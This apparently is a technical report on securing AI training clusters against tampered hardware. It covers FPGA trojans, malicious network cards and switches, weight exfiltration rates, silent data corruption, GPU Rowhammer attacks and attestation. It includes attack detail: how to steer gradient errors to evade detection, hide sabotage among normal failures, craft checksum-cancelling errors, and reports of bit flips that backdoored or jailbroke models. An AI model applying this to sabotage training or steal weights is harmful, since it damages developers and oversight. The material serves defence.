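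| How an owner could find the change | Compare results with trusted hardware; image the chip | Compare the bitstream with an approved copy; also the methods for accelerators |
| Remedy | Replace the chip | Reload a clean bitstream, or replace the chip if its fixed circuits are at fault |

Comparing an accelerator's results with those from trusted hardware can miss a trojan. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same model in software and looking for differences, but this exposes a trojan only if the test happens to trigger it. Two accelerators from the same batch may give the same wrong answer because both contain the trojan. Comparing against another manufacturer's chip avoids that problem, but the operator then has to allow for harmless rounding differences.

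Encryption can make an FPGA harder for its owner to check. An engineer can read an unencrypted design back from a 7-Series chip and confirm that it is correct. When encryption is on, the chip blocks readback through its external connections to stop attackers from copying the design. A laboratory that buys a network card with an encrypted FPGA can still compare the stored file with the maker's hash, if the maker has published one, but it can't see what circuit the file creates.

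## Tampered network equipment and what it can read or change

Almost everything valuable in a training run crosses the network, so an attacker who controls a network card or a switch may not need to alter an accelerator. How much the attacker gains depends on the device's place in the network and on whether it only forwards data or can also access memory.

### What travels on each link

The way a developer divides a training run among accelerators determines what goes over the wires. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give simple formulas for the amounts. Accelerators that hold copies of the same model exchange gradients, which take up

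*P* × *s* bytes,

where *P* is the number of weights and *s* is the number of bytes per value. Accelerators that hold successive layers of one model pass on activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. These take up

*B* × *T* × *d* × *s* bytes,

where *B* is the number of text sequences processed together, *T* is their length in tokens (short pieces of text), and *d* is how many values represent each token.

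At 2 bytes per value, a model with a trillion weights has 2 terabytes of gradients. One sequence of 8,192 tokens, with 16,384 values per token, produces about 268 megabytes of activations at each handover. Some training methods also send the weights, because each accelerator stores only part of them and fetches the rest when needed.

A single tapped link would usually reveal only a fragment of a very large model, since the model is split across many accelerators. Storage links are more useful to an attacker because complete checkpoints cross them, though often in pieces over several links.

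| Link | What it carries | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor to accelerator | Training data, commands, checkpoints on their way to storage | Available on recent Nvidia GPUs |
| Between accelerators in a server or rack | Activations, gradients, sometimes weights | Absent from Nvidia's Hopper GPUs; available on Blackwell and Rubin |
| Between racks | Activations, gradients, sometimes weights | Some network cards can add it |
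| Cluster to storage | Training data, checkpoints | Some network cards can add it |
| Between sites | Checkpoints, and gradients if one run spans several sites | Depends on the operator's equipment |

Operators generally have to turn this encryption on. Nvidia's GPUs encrypt their traffic in a confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a setup that begins with enabling this mode. On a Hopper server with eight GPUs, the mode encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but leaves the NVLink traffic between GPUs readable. Blackwell can encrypt both.

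Buyers had to wait for NVLink encryption on Blackwell. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer found that NVLink disappeared when he turned on the protected mode with eight GPUs, and Nvidia told him to wait for a later driver. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, encrypts every link across a rack of 72 GPUs.

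A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise Hopper's NVLink traffic. It added that NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode the signals may be hard to get. That would deter most criminals, but a state with the budget of RAND's SL5 attacker could probably build the equipment itself.

### How a network card reads memory

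Training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) because it moves data between machines without occupying their host processors. A transfer works roughly like this:

1. A program on server B tells its network card which region of memory other machines may use. The card issues a key for that region.
2. Server B sends the key and the memory address to server A.
3. Server A's card sends a request containing the key and the address, along with any data it wants to write.
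4. Server B's card checks the key, then reads or writes the memory directly. Server B's processor takes no part.

A network card can provide access to GPU memory. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how GPUs in IBM's Vela cluster use network cards to reach the memory of GPUs in other machines.

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with a valid key and address can use them to request data. Software on the host does not check the request, so a leaked key could let an intruder copy data at high speed without detection.

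A compromised card doesn't need to steal a key, because the card performs the check in step 4. Unlike a wiretap, which can only record what passes along the wire, the card can fetch data that nobody sent, such as weights waiting in GPU memory, and it can also write to memory. It could replace a gradient after the accelerator had calculated it correctly, and testing the accelerator would reveal no fault.

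A circuit called the IOMMU limits which parts of a server's memory each device can reach, so a well-configured server can keep a network card out of memory used by the operating system and unrelated programs. The IOMMU protects training data and gradients much less, because the card needs access to them to send and receive them.

An attacker can also abuse RDMA through a genuine card. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same machine's network controller. In tests on the two most popular implementations of a common storage protocol, the researchers used injected packets to get unauthorised access to networked drives, which might hold checkpoints on a training cluster.

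### Programmable network cards

Some network cards are themselves small servers. Nvidia calls its version a data processing unit, and the latest, BlueField-4, has a 64-core processor and 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. The unit runs networking, storage and security services that would otherwise run on the host.

This separation is useful when a customer controls the host, because the provider can enforce its rules on the card, where malicious software on the host can't easily change them. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* proposes moving storage access onto an earlier BlueField card for this reason, and using keys that expire quickly and cover only a small region of memory.

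But the same arrangement makes the card a better target. Nvidia describes BlueField-4 as a single trusted control point for setting up and isolating servers, so an attacker who altered its firmware could weaken the isolation while the host appeared normal. The card would also have enough computing power to search the traffic for specific data. It could not record everything, because traffic at its full speed of 800 gigabits per second would fill 128 gigabytes of memory in 1.3 seconds.

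### Switches that add up gradients

An ordinary switch can forward data without interpreting it. Some newer switches also perform part of the all-reduce. Each accelerator sends its gradients to the switch, which adds them and returns the total, so the accelerators don't need to pass partial sums among themselves.

In-network aggregation can make training much faster. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which introduced the SwitchML system, reported training up to 5.5 times faster on a single rack, though with much slower networks than today's. Nvidia says the switches in its Rubin racks can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half and shorten one kind of parallel training calculation by up to 20 percent.

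A malicious switch of this kind could return the same wrong total to every accelerator. Every copy of the model would then get the same wrong update, so the copies would still match. Altering data late in the ring arrangement described earlier would instead make them drift apart.

The operator could occasionally repeat an all-reduce without using the switch to add the numbers, then compare the totals. The comparison has to allow for rounding differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

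Encrypting the data sent between accelerators would normally keep a switch from reading it, but would also keep the switch from adding the numbers for an all-reduce. The operator can either give the switch the keys and trust it, or give up the faster all-reduce that adding in the switch allows. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would in principle avoid this choice, but it adds a great deal of computation and data.

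*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a prototype FPGA-based switch for all-reduce. Anyone who could load a new bitstream onto such a switch could change how it adds the values it receives.

### Optical modules

The transceivers that convert electrical signals to light are small, and technicians can replace them in seconds. A cluster with 10,000 optical links needs 20,000 of them, one for each end. A steady flow of replacements gives an attacker many chances to introduce a tampered one. CargoNet lists transceivers among the goods that thieves look for, so stolen ones may reach buyers through brokers.

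A malicious module would see all the traffic on its link but could not request anything from memory. It would have little room for extra electronics and would need a way to send out what it collected. Corrupting or dropping signals would be easier than stealing data. The network would detect most crude errors and send the data again, which would slow the run and look like an ordinary bad connection.

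No public case of a tampered optical module in an AI cluster appears to exist, so the threat is inferred from what a module could do. Nvidia's newest Ethernet switches have built-in optics instead of plug-in transceivers. The company made the change mainly to save power and reduce failures, but it also leaves fewer small parts for an attacker to swap. Buyers have to trust the switch maker for the optics as well.

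### How long it takes to steal a model

A compromised card can read data inside the cluster extremely quickly, but sending that data out of the building is much slower if the operator limits the outgoing connection. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each are 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
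| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At the highest speed, the theft would be over before anyone could respond to an alarm, but at the lowest, defenders would have half a year to detect it, and the model might be out of date by the time the last piece arrived.

For this reason Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 operators to physically limit outgoing data. Their draft places every machine that can access the weights in an isolated "Weight Enclave" and requires boundary hardware that can't send data faster than a fixed rate. Monitoring might miss a careful thief who hid the weights inside legitimate traffic, but the hidden data would still count towards the limit. Data too large to send within the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

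The draft leaves the exact bandwidth limit open. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second could carry roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text a second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers. A laboratory running many thousands of AI agents could easily exceed that, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

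A thief could also shrink the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually reduces quality somewhat but would cut the 185 days to 46. Four separate exits, each with the same limit, would have the same effect, so the operator has to cap the total across all exits.

Small secrets are much harder to protect this way. Ten megabytes of training code would take 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. An implant with its own radio would avoid the limit, so the SL5 draft also bans wireless devices and calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the weights.

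### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

According to Eclypsium, Cisco documented several cases in the 2000s and 2010s in which unauthorised resellers sold counterfeit routers, including to US government agencies. Some of the routers had modified firmware.

Counterfeiters may modify a router's firmware to make money rather than to spy on the customer. A common fraud is to relabel an old device as a newer model, and the device may then need altered firmware to report the false model number or pass the manufacturer's checks.

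A spy service cares who receives a tampered device, as the NSA did when it intercepted routers bound for Syria. Evidence of spying would include firmware that contacts an unknown computer, copies traffic or accepts a secret password, especially if such devices went to one chosen customer. Selling a fake router to a government agency is weak evidence by itself, because agencies buy a lot of routers.

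Counterfeit network equipment can leave a network open to spies even when the counterfeiter's motive is fraud. Eclypsium warns that counterfeit devices may never receive security updates or may contain fixed passwords. A counterfeiter who disables a signature check so that a fake router will start also removes a protection against later intruders.

Eclypsium, which sells tools for finding counterfeits, also repeats a 2019 estimate that 15 percent of spare and replacement parts for US Defense Department equipment are counterfeit. That figure covers many kinds of parts and can't be applied to switches in an AI cluster. Eclypsium explains more convincingly that counterfeits get in when authorised sellers run out of stock and buyers turn to unfamiliar ones. An operator whose expensive accelerators are idle because it lacks a switch has a strong reason to do that.

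### Encryption and message authentication

RDMA has no encryption of its own, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out. Its common Ethernet version, RoCE v2, adds a checksum to each packet to catch accidental damage, but an attacker who changes a packet can calculate a new checksum. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites earlier work showing that attackers could easily hijack RDMA connections despite the protocol's keys and packet numbers.

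The encryption that protects websites doesn't fit RDMA well. This encryption normally runs in software on the host, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that RDMA bypasses that software. Some network cards therefore encrypt the data themselves, using a protocol such as Google's PSP. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 card supports PSP and an older standard, IPsec.

As with FPGA bitstreams, encryption alone doesn't stop someone from changing the data. An attacker who altered encrypted gradients at random probably wouldn't know the result, but the receiver might decrypt them to nonsense and use them anyway. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Nvidia's GPUs use a method called AES-GCM to add an authentication tag to each message, which prevents this.

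The sender and receiver also each keep a counter that changes with every message. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver rejects it because the counter has already changed. An attacker can still block or delay messages, and Nvidia leaves denial of service outside the mode's protection.

A typical 16-byte tag adds only about 0.4 percent to a 4,096-byte message. The time encryption takes is harder to judge. Nvidia's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* says that leaving out NVLink encryption on Hopper improved performance, so the slowdown there was large enough to matter. According to the forum replies, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt at close to full speed. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected hardware, found no public measurements for Blackwell before it published its own in June.

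Where data is encrypted matters as much as how. If the network card encrypts the data, a tampered switch or optical module receives only encrypted data, but a tampered card can read everything. Encrypting inside the accelerator would protect the data from the card too. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on the links between accelerators, as well as encrypted paths that keep the host from reading the data. They note that current commercial accelerators fall short of SL5 and that new hardware features take years to develop.

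Nvidia's rack switches accept software updates while running and can redirect traffic around a fault. An intruder with access to the administrators' controls for these functions could install altered software or send traffic through a compromised device. Operators can put the controls on a separate management network, as they do for BMCs, but this requires extra switches, cables and dedicated workstations. The separation keeps out an intruder on the training network but does not protect against a switch that was altered before it arrived.

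### Links between sites

Some training runs are too large for one site's power supply. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated optical fibre to train a model together. They warn that attackers can target these connections to intercept or change the traffic. Unlike the cable inside its own building, an operator can't guard every metre of a connection that runs for several hundred kilometres.

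For links between SL5 facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so an attacker with a backdoor into one supplier's product would still have to defeat the other. If an attacker had an independent 5 percent chance of defeating each device, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because two suppliers may use the same chip or software library, and the same administrator may configure both devices badly.

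The second device costs money and makes the link less reliable. If each device is down 0.1 percent of the time, and the link stops whenever either one fails, expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. Letting traffic through unencrypted during a failure would remove the protection the devices provide. Spare pairs would reduce the downtime, but the draft lists their design as an unsolved problem. The draft also requires physical protection for cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted.

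Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. For now, their draft forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves and requires each enclave to be in a single facility, which rules out the usual way of training one model across several sites.

The draft speculates that sites doing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) could instead exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A courier carrying 2 terabytes a day would match an average speed of 185 megabits per second, far above a limit of 1 megabit per second. But if a run takes one step every ten seconds, each site would have to complete 8,640 steps a day without hearing from the others. The draft leaves open whether a leading laboratory could train a competitive model that way.

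## What corrupted hardware does to a training run

An attacker who can alter a gradient through a tampered accelerator or network card must still change it enough to affect the model. Much of the evidence on how large a change is needed comes from accidental hardware faults. Faulty chips sometimes give wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson attribute this to defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also list ageing parts, heat and, more rarely, radiation as causes.

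### One flipped bit

Developers often train in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign (*s*), eight for the exponent (*E*) and seven for the fraction (*F*). Apart from a few special codes, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *F*/128).

For 0.5, *s* is 0, *E* is 126 and *F* is 0. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises *E* to 254 and turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.504.

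The huge number is easy to notice because later calculations soon exceed the largest value the format can hold and produce infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). A NaN then spreads to almost everything calculated from it. The change to 0.504 is the smallest step bfloat16 can represent at that size, so it looks like ordinary rounding.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all gradients, so flipping it usually makes a gradient enormous.

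Altenbernd and colleagues tested each bit by simulating faults in matrix multiplications while training a small language model with 60 million parameters. They injected faults in about one step in ten, for 1,000 steps. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no measurable effect on the loss, which tracks the model's error. Flipping either of two middle exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping any of the three highest produced NaNs.

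Nearly all the measurable damage came from faults in the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates gradients. In some of these runs, the overall size of the gradient rose from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Real faults are much rarer than in these experiments, which Altenbernd and colleagues describe as stress tests.

### One worker among a thousand

Averaging dilutes a single worker's error. With 1,000 workers, one gradient that is too high by 5 raises the average by only 0.005. A device that adds 5 to the total before it is divided by 1,000 has the same small effect. But if an attacker adds 5 to the finished average, every recipient gets the full error.

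Averaging does little against the largest errors. Dividing 1.7 × 10³⁸ by 1,000 still leaves 1.7 × 10³⁵, and a NaN divided by 1,000 is still a NaN.

Many developers also clip the gradient, shrinking every value in it by the same factor if the gradient is too large. This prevents one enormous value from changing the weights too much, but it shrinks the correct values too, so the model learns almost nothing from that step.

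The copies of the model can end up with different weights if a wrong average gradient reaches only some of the workers. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 1.0, the step size is 0.1 and the correct average gradient is 2. One copy receives 2 and moves to 0.8, while the other receives 7 and moves to 0.3. Under this simple update rule, the gap of 0.5 remains even if both receive the same averages from then on, because all-reduce averages gradients, not weights. Each later average also combines gradients calculated from different weights, so it isn't quite right for either copy.

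A worker that receives the correct average but miscalculates its own update causes the same kind of drift.

### Fault rates in large runs

The best-known figures from large runs date from 2023 and 2024. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these at 1.4 percent of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

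Meta's figure works out to one incident every nine days. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every day and a half, though newer chips may be more or less reliable. Meta's true rate was probably higher, because the figure leaves out corruption that nobody noticed.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Their software made all healthy servers produce exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

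The researchers compared a faulty server's results with correct ones, first for individual parts of the model's calculation, then for the gradients from single training steps, and finally for the models after longer training. In the first two tests, they replaced the faulty results with the correct ones after each comparison, which stopped errors from building up.

Error rates varied widely among the 15 servers. The worst got 2.9 percent of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, while three made no errors in that test. Errors often came in bursts. Some individual values were wrong by factors of hundreds or more, but the total error in the gradient was at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's correct size, and below 2 percent on 12 of the servers.

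When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most servers, even though their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small error is enough to push training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

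When researchers fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on faulty servers, training took a different path, but most of the servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. The models' answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently.

But in one fine-tuning run, the loss jumped near the end, and the finished model got every question in a reading-comprehension test wrong, while the model from the healthy server scored about 91 percent. Similar jumps earlier in other runs did little lasting harm because the models had time to recover.

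### Why an attacker could do more than an accident

An attacker can choose when to cause an error. The failed fine-tuning run happened to go wrong near the end, but an attacker could wait until then deliberately.

The attacker may also be able to choose the error's direction. Errors in random directions partly cancel out, so if each of 10,000 steps adds an error of the same size, the total is typically about 100 times one error. If the errors all point the same way, the total is 10,000 times one error. The small gradient errors that Ma and colleagues found to be mostly harmless could therefore do much more damage if an attacker made them all point the same way, though they did not test this.

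Some parts of a model are also better targets than others. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier words matter for the next one, by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two small models (124 million and 135 million parameters). Faults in most parts of the forward pass, the half of a training step that runs data through the model, made the loss jump and then recover. Faults in the queries and keys, which an accident would hit only by chance, barely changed the loss at the time but did the most lasting damage.

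In other ways, these experiments exaggerate what an attacker could do. Ma and colleagues ran each whole model on a single faulty server, so its errors weren't averaged with results from healthy workers. In a large cluster, that averaging would dilute the errors from one altered accelerator, and the attacker might not know which calculation the chip was doing.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Researchers have caused errors in GPU memory with an attack called Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in nearby rows flip. The attacker runs ordinary software on the GPU and never alters the hardware, but the results show what a deliberate bit flip can do to a model.

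The attacks worked on Nvidia workstation GPUs with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. The main defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On these GPUs, ECC can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three may get past it.

| Attack | GPU and memory | ECC | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer* | A6000, GDDR6 | Off | One image model's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02% |
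| Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach* | A6000, GDDR6 | Off | Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0% |
| Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor* | A6000, GDDR6 | On | The GPU crashed about once an hour; one error went undetected |

*GPUHammer* needed to flip only one bit, the top exponent bit of one weight. Flips in fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is consistent with the 0.504 example. The 0.02 percent figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy.

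Turning on ECC stopped that attack and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia urged customers to turn it on.

*GPUBreach* showed that an attacker could take control of the GPU's memory, copy a language model's weights from it and alter the code that runs models. *GPUThor* produced thousands of times as many bit flips as the 2025 attack, enough that ECC could not always correct them. In tests of four sections of memory with ECC on, it caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that ECC missed.

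These results don't show that a leading training cluster is vulnerable. The attacker has to run software on the target GPU, which is much easier on a shared cloud machine than in a laboratory's private cluster. Leading clusters also mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, and neither *GPUHammer* nor *GPUThor* flipped any bits on the ones tested. However, those GPUs' built-in error correction can hide single flips from researchers, and Nvidia's notice suggests that several newer generations may be affected.

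The accuracy tests also used finished models. During training, one enormous weight would probably make the loss jump, and the operator could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Stopping or slowing a run

The strongest evidence is for sabotage that stops or slows a run. *GPUThor* crashed a real GPU with ECC enabled, and in experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, simulated faults filled models with NaNs. Accidental corruption has also interrupted real training runs, including Llama 3's.

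In the *GPUThor* test, the GPU ran for about an hour before each crash. With a typical cloud repair time of 18 minutes, it would be unavailable 22.7 percent of the time. If the other workers had to wait for it, the whole run would lose at least that much time. An operator would soon replace such a GPU, though, because within 18 hours it was marked as defective after a ninth serious error in one section of its memory.

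A patient saboteur could hide sabotage among ordinary failures. If six incidents were 1.4 percent of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's run, there were about 430 in total, or eight a day. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, says that a cluster of that size with a failure every three hours loses 8 to 17 percent of its training time to recovery. This is weak, second-hand evidence, but it implies that recovery takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes per failure. One extra failure a day would be very hard to spot, but would waste only 1 to 2 percent of the day.

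Failures would have to come every 30 to 60 minutes to waste half the cluster's time. The operator would certainly notice, but finding the cause could take much longer if the failures rotated among many altered devices.

### Lowering the model's quality

Deliberate bit flips on real GPUs have ruined image models that were already trained. The evidence about training runs is weaker, because it comes from accidental faults, which spoiled one fine-tuning run, and from simulated faults in small models.

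A saboteur would probably want the model to be slightly worse than it should be, so that the developers blame their data or methods. None of the experiments described here demonstrated this kind of sabotage. The real faults that Ma and colleagues studied mostly either didn't harm the model's accuracy or made the loss jump visibly.

Errors in the queries and keys might do lasting damage without an obvious jump. But an altered accelerator would first have to distinguish those calculations from many similar matrix multiplications. It is also unknown whether the damage would matter in a leading model, because the experiments that compared different parts of the model used models thousands of times smaller.

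### Planting a chosen behaviour

*GPUHammer* cites earlier research in which bit flips put backdoors into finished models. *GPUBreach* mentions another case in which GPU bit flips jailbroke a language model, making it ignore its safety training. The trojan described earlier, which replaced 30 parameters, also worked on a finished model.

This is harder during training because the weights keep changing, so an attacker would have to keep recalculating the right change to the gradients. An attacker who controlled one worker in 1,000 would also have to make each change 1,000 times larger to overcome the averaging, which would make the tampering easier to detect.

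Changing the training data would be simpler. A tampered network card could replace some of the text on its way to the accelerators, which would then calculate the harmful gradients themselves. This is plausible because a network card can reach the data, but as an attack on a large training cluster it remains conjecture.

### Repeating calculations

The most direct way to find a wrong result is to repeat the calculation and compare the two results. Repeating every calculation roughly doubles the compute, which is far too expensive for most training runs.

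Ma and colleagues suggest a version that uses less compute, in which one extra "shadow" worker repeats a different worker's calculation at each step. With 1,000 workers, this adds about 0.1 percent to the compute required. A worker that makes errors at every step would be caught within 1,000 steps, but an error in a single step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught. Google used spare machines in a similar way while training Gemini.

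Xia and colleagues repeat only the query and key calculations and look for abnormal changes elsewhere. They also scale up the gradients before calculating them, so that more exponent bits are 1 and a bit flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. These measures added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time in tests on models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Repeating a calculation works only if the same fault doesn't occur both times, which is a reasonable assumption for a temporary glitch but not for a hardware trojan.

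Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This worked in their tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it is designed to catch harmful jumps and could miss small, steady errors.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap check. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, to get *C*:

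| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, first row | 1 | 2 |
| *A*, second row | 3 | 4 |
| *B*, first row | 5 | 6 |
| *B*, second row | 7 | 8 |
| *C*, first row | 19 | 22 |
| *C*, second row | 43 | 50 |

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by *B* gives 62 and 72, which should match the column totals of *C*, and they do. If a fault turned the 50 in *C* into 51, its second column would add up to 73 and expose the error.

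For square matrices with *n* rows, the multiplication takes about *n*³ operations and the check about 3*n*². With 4,096 rows, the check adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic. The actual overhead is higher because the accelerator also has to move data, and Altenbernd and colleagues consider it significant given how rarely faults occur.

Checksums also miss many errors. They don't work well for the nonlinear parts of a model, and they have to allow for rounding differences, so they can miss small errors. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect the faults on their servers. Altenbernd and colleagues think this was because the faults were outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

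An attacker could also choose errors that cancel. Adding 1 to the 22 and subtracting 1 from the 50 leaves the column total at 72. Checking the row totals as well would catch this, but four changes that cancel in both the rows and the columns would pass both checks.

### Comparing copies and replaying checkpoints

Workers with copies of the same model can each compute a short hash of their weights and compare the results. Each worker has to read its weights only once. Reading 80 gigabytes at 3 terabytes a second would take about 27 milliseconds, or 0.3 percent of a ten-second step.

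The comparison detects copies that have drifted apart but misses a gradient that was already wrong when all-reduce averaged it. It also needs complete copies, which some training methods don't keep because they divide the weights among workers.

An operator can look for shared errors by going back to a saved checkpoint, repeating the training up to the next one and comparing the weights. Repeating a stretch takes as much compute as the original, so repeating 5 percent of the run adds 5 percent to the total. A random 5 percent sample would have a 5 percent chance of finding the corruption if an attacker corrupted only one stretch between checkpoints, and about a 92 percent chance if the attacker corrupted 50.

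The repeat has to use the same data and the same order of operations, or harmless rounding differences will soon make the weights diverge.

Checkpoints also help with recovery. If the operator discovers corruption six hours after it began, the run has to restart from a checkpoint at least six hours old. For a fault noticed at once, Guo and Tomlinson describe a method called dynamic replay, which repeats only the lost or corrupted part of a step.

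### Faults that wait for a trigger

As explained earlier, testing accelerators before a run may miss a trojan that waits for a rare input or a certain time.

Checking a server more closely can make its errors less frequent. One server tested by Ma and colleagues made errors at every step when they checked only its gradients, but very few when they checked each part of the calculation. They think the extra checks left the accelerator less busy, which made the fault less likely. An attacker could design a trigger that responds only to the heavy, steady load of real training.

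Repeating part of the actual training run on a second accelerator is a better test, because if the original result is wrong, the trojan's trigger has already fired. But the repeat reveals the error only if the second accelerator doesn't contain the same trojan and the operator repeats the part of the run that the attacker corrupted.

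## Attestation, and the physical attacks that forge it

Attestation gives an operator evidence of which firmware an accelerator started and whether it is the accelerator the operator bought. The accelerator signs a report of its identity and firmware, and another computer, the verifier, checks the report before sending the accelerator any secrets. Repeating a calculation can expose a wrong result, but it doesn't provide this evidence.

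### From a secret key to a signed report

The signing key belongs to the accelerator's root of trust, which starts before the rest of the chip. Designs differ in detail, but a check usually goes like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into the chip, often by permanently setting tiny fuses, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At every start, code fixed in the chip hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on. These hashes are the accelerator's measurements.
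3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
4. The accelerator signs a report containing the challenge and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the accelerator up to the maker's main key, which it already has.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

If everything matches, the verifier might release the key that decrypts the model's weights.

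Many devices fold the successive hashes into one stored value, *M*. For each new piece of firmware *F*,

*M* becomes H(*M* ‖ H(*F*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values together. Firmware that runs later can add to *M*, but it can't restore the value that genuine firmware would have produced, because nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards.

Suppose a laboratory checks two accelerators of the same model, and someone has altered the firmware of the second. The hashes here are shortened to four characters.

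| Check | Genuine firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge sent | 5e07 | a3b9 |
| Challenge in the report | 5e07 | a3b9 |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Certificate chain | Leads to the maker | Leads to the maker |
| Measurement | 7c1e | 91d4 |
| Approved value | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The second accelerator fails attestation even though its report is authentic. The altered firmware could not change its own measurement, because the chip took the measurement before running the firmware. If an attacker edited the report to show 7c1e, the signature would no longer match. Replaying an old report from the first accelerator would also fail, because that report would contain the wrong challenge.

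### DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

Three industry projects cover different parts of this process. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard for deriving a device's keys from its firmware. The chip starts with a unique secret, *U*, and hashes the first piece of firmware, *F*. It then computes

*C* = HMAC(*U*, H(*F*)),

where HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. The chip blocks access to *U* until the next restart and passes *C* to the firmware, which uses it to generate keys. If someone changes a single bit of *F*, the firmware receives a different *C*. It can't work out the old keys because *U* is out of reach.

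Each piece of firmware does the same for the next and signs a certificate that includes the next piece's hash. An attacker who alters the first piece therefore gets keys that the maker never certified. If the attacker alters a later piece, the certificates are valid but contain the wrong hash.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for the messages between a device and its verifier. It covers how to request certificates, send a challenge, ask for signed measurements and agree on keys for an encrypted connection. One verifier can therefore check devices from several makers, though it still needs each maker's approved values for the measurements.

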